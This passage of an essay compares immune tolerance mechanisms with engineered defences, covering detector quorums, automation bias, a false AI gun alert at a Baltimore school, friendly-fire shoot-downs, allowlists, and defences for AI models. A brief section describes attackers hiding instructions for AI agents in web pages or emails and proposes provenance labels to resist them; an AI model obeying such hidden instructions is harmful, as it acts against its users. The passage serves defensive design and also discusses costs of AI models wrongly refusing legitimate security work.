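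The two versions confirm different things. Bretscher and Cohn's second cell recognizes the antigen itself, whereas costimulation comes from the cell that displays the antigen. Dendritic cells provide the costimulation a new T cell needs only after they detect trouble. Costimulation therefore indicates that something is wrong nearby, as in the infected liver, but not that the displayed fragment is foreign. It would confirm nothing if antigen-presenting cells always carried the same amount of B7, because B7 would then be equally available for self and foreign fragments.

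An engineer can copy the immune system by requiring a second signal to confirm a detector's alarm and by disabling the detector if that signal doesn't come. LISYS, for example, deleted detectors whose alarms the operator didn't confirm.

### Waiting for a quorum

Some immunologists think an attack also requires enough T cells to react at once, a requirement they call quorum sensing. Sodi and colleagues present it as one possible reason tolerance is so robust even though the thymus deletes so few self-reactive cells.

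Suppose that 60 T cells near one dendritic cell could recognise a virus fragment and another 60 could recognise a fragment of self. If the thymus deletes two thirds of the self-reactive cells, 20 remain. If each cell acted alone, the attack on self would be a third as strong as before. If a response required at least 30 cells, there would be no attack on self, and the response to the virus would be unaffected.

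Best, Chain and Watkins (2015), in *Immune Tolerance Maintained by Cooperative Interactions between T Cells*, modelled how a body might learn such a threshold. A dendritic cell touches 10 to 20 T cells at any moment and 200 to 400 an hour. In the model, it adds up how strongly they bind:

total binding = x₁b₁ + x₂b₂ + … + x_N b_N

Here x₁ is the number of T cells of the first kind and b₁ is how strongly each of them binds to the fragments on display. The dendritic cell doesn't need to detect which fragment or T cell caused the binding. If the total passes a threshold, a resting dendritic cell kills some of the bound T cells, and this continues until the reaction to self stays near or below the threshold. Best and colleagues simulated this killing. They also suggest that passing the threshold in a dendritic cell activated by danger signals would start an attack, but they did not simulate that.

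Camaglia, Ryvkin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying changes in the T cell receptor repertoire during thymic development*, cite an experimental estimate that the minimum quorum is 30 activated T cells. Those cells were already active, so the figure doesn't show that it takes 30 to begin an attack. Other experiments on crowding among T cells also mostly concern what happens after activation. *Quorum Sensing by Monocyte-Derived Populations* reports that the density of T cells influences whether they become fighters or long-lived memory cells, and that they need a certain density to build up enough of the messenger IL-2 to keep multiplying, though too much IL-2 kills them. These findings are better evidence that numbers affect the size of an attack than that they affect its start. *Quorum sensing via dynamic cytokine signaling comprehensively explains divergent patterns* predicts from a model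 that pooling signals also makes helper T cells better at discounting misleading ones.

Camaglia and colleagues' results show why pooling could work. They compared receptors from mature mouse T cells with receptors from cells dying in the thymus. A single receptor sequence gave little indication of which group it came from. But when they combined the predictions for 30 sequences from the same group, the combined prediction would rank a set from one group above a set from the other more than 85% of the time. Many weak predictions can together provide strong evidence, provided that they are not all wrong for the same reason.

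### The arithmetic of joint errors

Suppose ten detectors examine every case, each wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, and the defence responds only if at least three flag the same case. If their errors are independent, the chance that none flags a given harmless case is 0.99^10, or 90.4382%. The chance that exactly one does is 9.1352%, and that exactly two do, 0.4152%. That leaves about 0.011% for three or more, or roughly one harmless case in 9,000.

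Now suppose that half of each detector's errors have a common cause, such as a reflection that makes an object look like a gun to all ten. In 0.5% of harmless cases, all ten err together. In the rest, each errs about 0.5% of the time, and three err at once in only about 0.0015% of cases. The joint error rate is therefore about 0.5%, which is 44 times higher than if the errors were independent, even though each detector is as accurate as before.

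The table compares different quorums. The last column assumes that each detector catches half of all real threats, independently of the others.

| Detectors that must agree | Harmless cases flagged, independent errors | Harmless cases flagged, half of errors shared | Threats caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 5.4% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.43% | 0.61% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 0.011% | 0.50% | 94.5% |
| 5 | 0.0000024% | 0.50% | 62.3% |

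If the errors are partly shared, raising the quorum from three to five barely reduces false alarms and misses another third of the threats. Requiring all ten detectors to agree would still flag 0.5% of harmless cases, while requiring agreement between two fully independent detectors would flag only 0.01%. Independence therefore matters more than the number of checks. Even if only one in a hundred of each detector's errors had a common cause, a quorum of three would flag 0.021% of harmless cases, nearly double the rate with fully independent errors.

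With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a quorum of three has a precision of about 45% if errors are independent, but less than 2% if half of the errors are shared. An operator who multiplies the error rates together is assuming independence, and will expect a precision of about 45% when the true figure may be below 2%.

Every rule that requires confirmation causes some threats to be missed. If two detectors each catch 90% of threats and work independently, both will catch only 81%, so requiring both nearly doubles the misses, from 10% to 19%. If each catches 50%, both will catch only 25%. Requiring only a few of many detectors to agree misses fewer threats, as the table shows, but a clever attacker can also make the detectors all miss the same threat, for example with a disguise that fools every camera.

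T cells' errors are partly independent because each kind of receptor arises at random, but the cells all train in the same thymus. If the AIRE gene fails, many T cells that react to the same organs' proteins escape together. Requiring several T cells to agree then gives much less protection because they share the same gap in training. Ten face-recognition programs trained on the same photographs would have a similar problem, and ten vendors' products built on the same underlying model would have a worse one.

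### People as the second signal

Many defences rely on a person for confirmation. This works well when the person has information the system lacks, as when a bank customer knows whether they bought a camera in Lisbon. It works less well when the person is shown the system's classification and then checks it against the same picture.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it in about two thirds of cases, even though accurate gauges contradicted it. Automation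 bias can therefore lead people both to miss threats and to respond when they shouldn't.

Experts make the same mistake as students in a simulator, who have little training and little at stake. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess breast X-rays and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures for the most experienced were 82% and 46%, so experience helped a good deal, but even they were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

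Training people about AI doesn't seem to be enough either. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI worked through six written cases. Half received correct advice from a language model, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73%. The trial was small, and doctors may check more carefully with a real patient, or less carefully when they are busy.

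Requiring confirmation protects people less when the reviewer tends to repeat the machine's errors. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, and a reviewer working alone would wrongly approve 20% of those. Confirmation would then cut wrongful responses to 0.2% of harmless cases. If seeing the machine's verdict raised the reviewer's error rate to 80%, the figure would be 0.8%. Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the machine's, or they could use different evidence, such as a second camera angle or a call to somebody at the scene. Both take time, and air-defence crews may have only seconds.

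### The alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, a confirmation process in Baltimore County, Maryland, correctly rejected a gun alert within two minutes, but police came anyway. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security-camera images for guns. Omnilert's staff review what the software flags and forward some of it to the school system. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) explains that the school system's trained safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, after which nobody should do anything more. Principals and others receive the same alerts, but only for their information.

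That evening, a 16-year-old student named Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating Doritos. The school system gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the police department review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
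| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police drew their guns on Allen, who told the television station WMAR that they handcuffed him. Allen and three friends, all Black, sued on 17 November 2026. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises their account, which no court has yet tested. They allege that at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn. The officers allegedly ordered all four onto their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. When the officers found no weapon, one allegedly said, "It's the Omnilert."

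Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, rather than to the bag alone, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation. The alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to zoom in. Zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that they noticed that message only after police had cleared the school grounds.

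The lawsuit puts more blame on the people involved. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, reports in *Omnilert* that the complaint alleges the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active. The complaint also alleges that Omnilert was negligent and that school officials had no adequate procedures to stop an armed response to a false alert. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, because it detected a possible threat and passed it to people for review.

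*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the software's initial flags, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the schools in two years required a call to the police. Together, these figures suggest that fewer than one in 2,500 initial flags required such a call. The lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, but some of those alerts concerned replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look.

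The lawsuit also alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. If so, that number was probably a raw score rather than a true probability, since hardly any alerts turned out to need the police. A principal who reads it as a probability will think there is almost certainly a gunman outside.

The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias, reasoning that the software considers objects and movement rather than race or gender. But face-recognition software can have very different error rates for different groups even when it isn't given their race, so only a comparison of Omnilert's false alarms across groups could show whether it treats them alike. Allen's grandfather also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which concerns possible bias in the people who handled the alert.

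### Confirmation that can't be bypassed

A T cell that receives no second signal doesn't attack. At Kenwood, the second signal was negative, but the response started anyway because the cancellation was only a message and didn't prevent any of the 15 recipients from calling for a response. The principal's call also hid where the information came from. It sounded to the officers like a witness report, but it was based on the same camera image that safety staff had already dismissed. Somebody at the precinct could reasonably have counted the camera and the principal as two sources.

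Alerts that bypass review can matter more than the quality of the review. Suppose a school system receives 1,000 false alerts and its reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of them, leading to ten armed responses. If another 2% reach the police without review, they lead to 20 more armed responses, for a total of about 30. Even perfect reviewers would prevent only about a third of these.

The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same display, and training senior staff and police twice a year. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained its administrators, though nobody had been able to show investigators attendance records for the original training. These steps should make a repeat less likely, but they still depend on everybody noticing a message. WMAR's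 *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also found that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

The Lawyers' Committee goes further. It wants cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, and dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers. It also wants officers to know when a call began with an AI alert, and designated reviewers to agree before anyone can override a cancellation. At Kenwood, a dispatcher who looked up the alert would have seen that it had been canceled more than ten minutes earlier.

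However, requiring confirmation without exception would be dangerous. A principal who sees a gunman through the window must be able to call the police without anybody's approval, and a reviewer's mistaken decision to cancel a real alert shouldn't be final. The need for confirmation has to depend on the caller's evidence, not who is calling. A call based only on the camera should require confirmation, but somebody who has seen a gun has new evidence and can bypass that step. In practice, the dispatcher would have to ask callers whether they saw the gun themselves.

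Confirmation also takes time, and two minutes is a long wait if the gun is real, although the school could lock its doors in the meantime. Nor does confirmation help when the detector raises no alarm. A student injured in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, in which a 16-year-old girl died, has also sued Omnilert. According to Matthews, the student alleges that the system was running but failed to identify the gun before the shooting began.

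### The European Union's two-person rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires at least two people to separately verify and confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone using the system takes any action or decision based on it. These systems identify people from a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The people confirming the match must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate.

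However, the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the people an error would harm most may be the least protected.

The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect that July, postponed it to 2 December 2027.

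Two reviewers who work separately can still make the same errors. If each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, they will both confirm 1% of those matches. But software that searches a large database tends to return people who resemble the suspect, and a strong resemblance can fool both reviewers. If half of each reviewer's errors are on matches that fool both, they will both confirm about 5%. The Act requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, but being aware of it did not protect the doctors in Pakistan. An operator could make the second review more useful by hiding the first reviewer's answer and the software's score, and by adding evidence unrelated to the face, such as whether the person was in the country on the day of the crime.

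## Recognising friends by identification, allowlists and verified access

A defence can look for proof that someone is a friend instead of collecting more evidence that they are a threat. An employee's pass is such proof at an office door. Natural killer cells check for a molecule that most healthy cells carry, and air forces check for a coded radio reply. The hard part is deciding what to do about someone who has no proof.

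### The missing-self rule

Natural killer (NK) cells are white blood cells that kill some infected cells and tumour cells. *Fifty Years of Natural Killer Cells* (Lundqvist, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Rolf Kiessling came across them in Stockholm in the early 1970s. He was testing whether immunised mice could attack a tumour, and found to his annoyance that spleen cells from ordinary mice killed the tumour cells too.

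One clue to how NK cells choose their targets came from crossbred mice. *Immune selection during tumor checkpoint inhibition therapy* reports that the offspring of two inbred strains could reject bone marrow from either parent. This was unexpected because the offspring inherit MHC molecules, which display protein fragments to T cells, from both parents, so neither parent's marrow contains anything foreign to them.

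In a 1981 thesis, Klas Kärre, one of Kiessling's students, proposed that the marrow, which carried only one parent's MHC molecules, provoked the attack because it lacked the other parent's. This idea became known as "missing self". Kärre compared the problem to the Swedish Navy's attempts at the time to tell foreign submarines from its own. A navy doesn't need a description of every foreign submarine if it can recognise its own.

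*Paths taken towards NK cell–mediated immunotherapy of human cancer* describes the experiment that tested this. The researchers took mouse tumour cells that NK cells ignored and produced mutants without MHC class I, the type of MHC molecule that nearly all healthy cells carry. NK cells killed the mutants. When the researchers restored the missing molecules, the cells became resistant again, so the lack of MHC class I, and not some other effect of the mutations, had made them vulnerable.

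MHC might have protected the cells by hiding something that NK cells attack, or by switching the NK cells off. Wayne Yokoyama's group found a receptor on some mouse NK cells that binds to particular MHC molecules. NK cells with this receptor couldn't kill tumour cells that carried a matching molecule unless antibodies blocked either the receptor or the molecule, so MHC works by switching NK cells off.

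The rule makes it harder for viruses to hide. T cells find infected cells by the fragments that MHC class I displays, and *NK Cell Development in Times of Innate Lymphoid Cell Diversity* notes that many viruses interfere with this display. The interference hides the infected cell from T cells but can also remove the signal that restrains NK cells.

Under the original hypothesis, missing MHC class I could be enough to make a cell a target. Red blood cells are evidence against this, because they carry no MHC class I and NK cells leave them alone. *Exploiting NK Cell Surveillance Pathways for Cancer Therapy* explains that NK cells also need activating signals, such as molecules that cells display when they are stressed or infected. MHC class I and activating signals can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations.

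| MHC class I | Activating signals | Example | What the NK cell does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Weak | Healthy cell | Spares it |
| Absent | Weak | Red blood cell | Spares it |
| Absent | Strong | Infected cell whose virus has removed its MHC | Kills it |
| Present | Strong | Stressed cell that still has its MHC | Depends on which signals are stronger |

Missing identification removes a signal that inhibits the NK cell, but the cell still needs an activating signal to attack. Having identification doesn't guarantee safety. *The Role of Killer Ig-like Receptors in Diseases from A to Z* describes how enough stress molecules on a target can lead an NK cell to destroy it, while enough inhibitory molecules prevent the attack.

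An NK cell with no receptor for the body's own MHC could be dangerous, because it couldn't detect the MHC that identifies healthy cells and would get no stop signal from them. Lundqvist and colleagues report that such cells respond only weakly. An engineer could copy this by making a defence less aggressive whenever its system for recognising friends fails.

### How much a missing reply proves

Air defences use a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that a ground station or aircraft sends a signal, and a transponder on the other aircraft replies. IFF has five modes, which can work together or alone. In the 2003 Iraq war, all coalition aircraft used Mode 1, an unencrypted code. Mode 4 is encrypted, which makes a reply harder to forge.

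Despite its name, IFF (identification friend or foe) can identify only friends. An aircraft that doesn't reply could be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. A friend can also go unrecognised because one side has the wrong codes, the equipment sending the question is faulty, or the computer doesn't attach the reply to the right track (the radar system's record of one moving object).

The value of a missing reply as evidence depends on how often friends fail to reply:

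odds of hostile after no reply = odds before × P(no reply if hostile) / P(no reply if friendly)

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, reviewed the Patriot air-defence system's performance in Iraq. In 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If missiles never replied to identification queries and 2% of friendly flights failed to, a missing reply would multiply the odds that an object was hostile by 50. But 820 friendly flights and nine missiles would fail to reply, so about 99% of the objects that didn't reply would be friendly.

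The defence therefore needs other evidence, such as a flight path like a missile's. If one in 100 of the silent friendly flights looked like a missile at some point, about eight would remain alongside the nine missiles. If one in 1,000 did, fewer than one would remain, so defining a missile's flight path narrowly makes the combined evidence much stronger.

When the defence's own IFF equipment is broken, it receives no reply from either friends or enemies. The two probabilities in the formula are then both 1, so a missing reply is not evidence of either. Operators who don't know about the fault will still treat the missing reply as evidence.

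### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

On 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery was there to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. As the Tornado began descending towards its base, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

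The Royal Air Force's inquiry, summarised by the Ministry of Defence, found that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply. The cockpit didn't necessarily show such failures, so the crew didn't know about the fault. Ground staff had checked the Mode 4 equipment before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft replied to any IFF signal during the whole mission. Crews had a procedure for aircraft with broken IFF, but they could use it only if they knew about the fault.

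The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but it hadn't loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through another battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and the inquiry concluded that it should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

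The US investigation gave more weight to the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the investigation concluded that a transponder failure led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The British inquiry agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shoot-down. But it also listed the rules as a contributing factor, because they allowed a crew to fire at a friendly aircraft in self-defence after the computer had misclassified it.

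On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then made it too. According to the official summary, the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". They were all detecting the same object, but their agreement was poor evidence of what it was. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

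Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The units mistakenly engaged only about one in 20,000 friendly flights (two of 41,000), but because there were so few missiles, these errors made up 18% of the engagements. A precision of 82% would be excellent for a fraud filter, but here the two errors killed three people.

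Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Hawley reports that developers never fully fixed the problem and that crews didn't learn about it in training. Instead, the Army taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The Defense Science Board found the operating procedure "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack but not a sky with thousands of friendly flights for every missile. It also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

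Patriot's computer can handle the whole process in automatic mode. In semiautomatic mode, it classifies objects, checks their IFF and recommends what to do, but a person decides whether to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army’s Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) reports that the Army no longer uses the automatic mode because of past friendly-fire incidents. Ending its use removes one danger, but the crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves. A human decision adds little protection if automation bias leads the operator to accept the computer's classification.

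### The US Navy shoots down its own jet

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from drones and missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi movement. The cruiser fired one missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

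The crew of USS Gettysburg mistook the Navy jets for anti-ship missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy's investigation found repeated faults in the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The display was sometimes out of date, and the ship's systems sometimes failed to match IFF information with shared radar tracks. The crew on duty didn't know the IFF wasn't working.

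The ship had also repeatedly lost Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it was down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". This label should have left open the possibility that the jets were friendly, but together with the Houthi attack and the mistaken belief about the landings, it made it seem more plausible that they were attacking.

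Somebody then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. A quick order might still have come too late for the second jet, since the ship fired both missiles within about a minute, but it could have protected others. The ship had also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

Investigators held the commanding officer responsible despite the faults, because other information should have prevented the decision to fire. They also found that the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem extended beyond this ship and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million fixing deficiencies in the weapon system.

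### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es over Kuwait during an Iranian attack, according to the US military's Central Command in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived.

People familiar with the incident suspected a Kuwaiti fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, although "air defences" may suggest a ground battery. The magazine could not establish whether the American jets had their IFF switched on. A former US fighter pilot told it that having IFF off wouldn't have justified an attack, because a pilot who gets no friendly reply should identify the aircraft by sight and look for hostile intent. This rule closely resembles the one NK cells follow.

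On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that this assessment was preliminary and a full investigation was continuing. Both 2026 incidents show that friendly fire remains a danger, but there isn't enough evidence to say whether IFF failed in either.

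### Classification errors and communication failures

The older cases involve several different faults, which need different repairs.

| Aircraft | Identification | Classification | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Transponder faulty, and battery without Mode 1 codes | Broad criteria matched a descending jet to a missile | Battery had poor links to other units |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Not explained in the official summary | Two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for a missile | Messages arrived, but reinforced the mistake |
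| Super Hornet, 2024 | Ship's IFF unreliable | Crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile | Link 16 losses, and nobody told the crew on duty about the IFF fault |

Better classification criteria might have saved the Tornado even with its broken transponder. So might better communication, because somebody with more information could have told the crew that a friendly aircraft was there. For the F/A-18 in 2003, a link to somebody who knew where the jet was would have been more useful than a faster link between the same three groups, which could have spread their mistake sooner.

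Some measures reveal identification faults before anyone has to decide whether to shoot. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off and that cockpit warnings cover every type of IFF failure. A ship could also regularly test its equipment on aircraft it already knows are friendly. If several don't reply, the fault is probably on the ship.

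The Defense Science Board also recommended safe return corridors, which are routes home for friendly aircraft. Air-defence crews can use a corridor to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed, but only if they know about the corridor. The Tornado was already following the published speed and height procedures for returning to its base, but whoever wrote them had not accounted for the Patriot batteries' positions. An enemy who discovers a corridor can also use it.

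### Allowlists

An allowlist is a list of approved people, programs or actions. The strictest kind blocks everything that isn't on the list, so a missing entry is enough to trigger a response. NK cells, by contrast, spare red blood cells even though these lack the "self" marker found on most of the body's cells.

Strict allowlists can still be sensible when a wrongful response does little harm. A company might let only approved programs run on its payment terminals. Those terminals need few programs, and an engineer who wants to add one can wait a day for approval. The same rule on a researcher's laptop would constantly block useful work. In air defence, the rule would mean shooting at every aircraft whose identification failed.

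A defence can also use an allowlist only to guard against its own mistakes. An antivirus program could keep a list of genuine Windows files and require extra confirmation before quarantining any of them. This could have stopped the McAfee update from quarantining svchost.exe and disabling computers. The list would need to identify each file by its exact contents, because malicious software can easily copy a name. It would also need to include new versions promptly, or it would not protect files changed by a Windows update.

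Approval shouldn't exempt a program from all further checks. An attacker can use a legitimate administration tool to delete files, so a defence still needs to respond to strong evidence of harm from an approved program. Otherwise, attackers can use any program on the allowlist to avoid detection.

### Provenance labels for AI agents

AI agents need to know where their instructions come from, because an attacker may have hidden some in a web page or email. A provenance label records the source of a piece of text, and the software around the model can attach this label when the text arrives.

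Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, compares such labels to MHC molecules and proposes using the labels to control what an agent may do. Under this design, nothing written in a text can raise that text's level of trust, so a web page presented as a message from the user would keep its web-page label. Banu has built a version of the system with 1,813 software tests. These tests can show that the labels work as designed, but measuring how often the labels block legitimate work requires trying them on realistic tasks.

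The label "untrusted" isn't evidence of an attack. Most web pages and emails are harmless, and agents often need information from them, such as the account number on an emailed bill. Blocking every action that depends on an untrusted source would block legitimate actions, just as firing at every aircraft that doesn't identify itself would hit friendly ones.

### Verified access for security professionals

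Requests about computer security are particularly hard for AI developers to classify. A company's engineer may ask a model to find weaknesses in a program so they can be repaired, and a criminal may ask the same question to break in. If the words are identical, a filter that examines only the words cannot distinguish the two requests, so it must either block both or allow both.

One solution is verified access. A developer checks a customer's identity, employer or professional record, then lets the model accept some requests from that customer that it would otherwise refuse. The developer can limit this access to certain kinds of work, or to systems that the customer owns or has permission to test.

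Suppose one customer in 1,000 is malicious, and a certain security question is 50 times as common among malicious customers as among harmless ones. An unverified customer who asks it has about a 5% chance of being malicious. But security professionals ask such questions every day, so the question is almost no evidence of malice when it comes from one of them. If one verified professional in 1,000 is malicious, the chance stays at about 0.1% after they ask it.

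Suppose also that helping an attacker does 49 times as much harm as refusing a harmless customer. The cost rule for responses then gives a threshold of 2%, so the developer should refuse the unverified customer and help the verified one. These figures are invented, but they show how verification can change the best response to the same question. For a question that could help someone cause a catastrophe, the threshold might be so low that verification wouldn't be enough.

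About 95% of the unverified customers this rule refuses are harmless. Many of them could still get help if the model explained how to repair a weakness without showing how to exploit it, or if the developer offered a quick way to apply for verification.

To know whether verified access works, a developer needs to measure wrongful refusals separately for verified and unverified defenders. A low average could hide a high rate among the unverified, as it did for the night staff whose logins the intrusion detector flagged. The developer could also lower the average by verifying more employees of large companies, even if nothing improved for anyone else. Separate rates still leave out defenders who gave up after earlier refusals, so the real problem could be larger. Counting wrongly rejected applicants would reveal some of what these rates miss.

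### The costs of proving identity

An attacker who steals an identity gets the trust meant for someone else. Suppose thieves control five of 1,000 verified accounts and use each to ask ten times as many sensitive questions as an honest customer does. They would then ask nearly 5% of those questions, well above the 2% threshold in the example. A developer therefore has to keep monitoring accounts after verifying their owners. It could ask customers to prove their identity again when their behaviour changes sharply, though this may also affect honest customers who start a new project.

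Making identification harder to forge doesn't make it more reliable for friends. Mode 4's encryption makes a false reply harder to produce, but a friendly aircraft whose transponder has no power still can't reply. Similarly, asking security professionals for more documents may keep out some impostors but also exclude genuine professionals who can't supply them.

Those people may include students, independent researchers, volunteers who maintain free software, and professionals in countries whose documents the developer can't check. Some of them protect systems that millions of people use. If developers accept only employees of well-known companies, they will give the best defensive tools to organisations that already have the most resources. They could also accept other evidence, such as a record of responsibly reporting weaknesses or a recommendation from a verified colleague, though such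 evidence takes more work to check and attackers may forge it too.

Identification also reduces privacy. A developer that knows its customers' names can link each customer to their questions, which may reveal weaknesses their employers haven't fixed yet. A thief who stole those records would learn whom to attack and how. The developer can reduce this risk by having a separate organisation check identities and by storing only the result, but investigators may then find it harder to trace misuse. Aircraft identification has a similar drawback, because an enemy may be able to detect a transponder's radio reply.

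## Limiting, slowing and stopping the response

Testing, confirmation and identification miss some errors, so the harm from a defence also depends on what happens after a wrong decision. The immune system constantly restrains T cells that could attack the body. Engineers can restrain a defensive AI system by making its responses gradual, temporary and easy to undo.

### Self-reactive T cells under restraint

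Mary Brunkow, Fred Ramsdell and Shimon Sakaguchi won the 2025 Nobel Prize in medicine for work showing that self-reactive T cells survive in healthy people and that regulatory T cells hold them back.

The Nobel Prize's *They understood how the immune system is kept in check* (2025) traces the discovery to an experiment in which researchers removed the thymus from newborn mice, expecting to weaken their immune systems. Mice operated on three days after birth instead developed a range of autoimmune diseases. In 1982, Sakaguchi and colleagues showed that injecting T cells from normal mice of the same strain could prevent these diseases, so some normal T cells had to be protective.

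Many immunologists doubted this. Nobel Prize's *Immune tolerance* (2025) explains that an earlier theory of "suppressor T cells" had collapsed after geneticists found that a stretch of mouse DNA central to it did not exist. In 1995 Sakaguchi reported that a surface protein called CD25 could be used to tell the protective cells apart from the rest. His team took helper T cells from healthy mice, removed those that carried CD25, and injected the rest into mice without a thymus. The injected cells had done no harm in the healthy mice, but the recipients developed inflammation of the thyroid, stomach, pancreas, adrenal glands and joints. If the team also injected the CD25 cells soon afterwards, the disease did not develop.

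CD25 was an imperfect marker because ordinary T cells also carry some of it when active. Research on scurfy mice, a strain that appeared by chance in an American laboratory in the 1940s, led to a better one. Male scurfy mice have scaly skin and swollen lymph glands, and die within weeks as T cells destroy their organs. Brunkow and Ramsdell narrowed the search for the mutation to about 500,000 of the 170 million DNA letters in the X chromosome. This region contained 20 genes, and the last one they examined had two extra letters that cut its protein short. They named the gene Foxp3 and showed that adding a working copy saved the mice.

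In 2001, they and their collaborators found that mutations in the human version, FOXP3, cause IPEX, a disease that attacks several organs in young boys and is fatal without a stem cell transplant. Two years later, Sakaguchi's group showed that regulatory T cells depend on Foxp3, and that inserting the gene into ordinary T cells turns them into regulatory ones.

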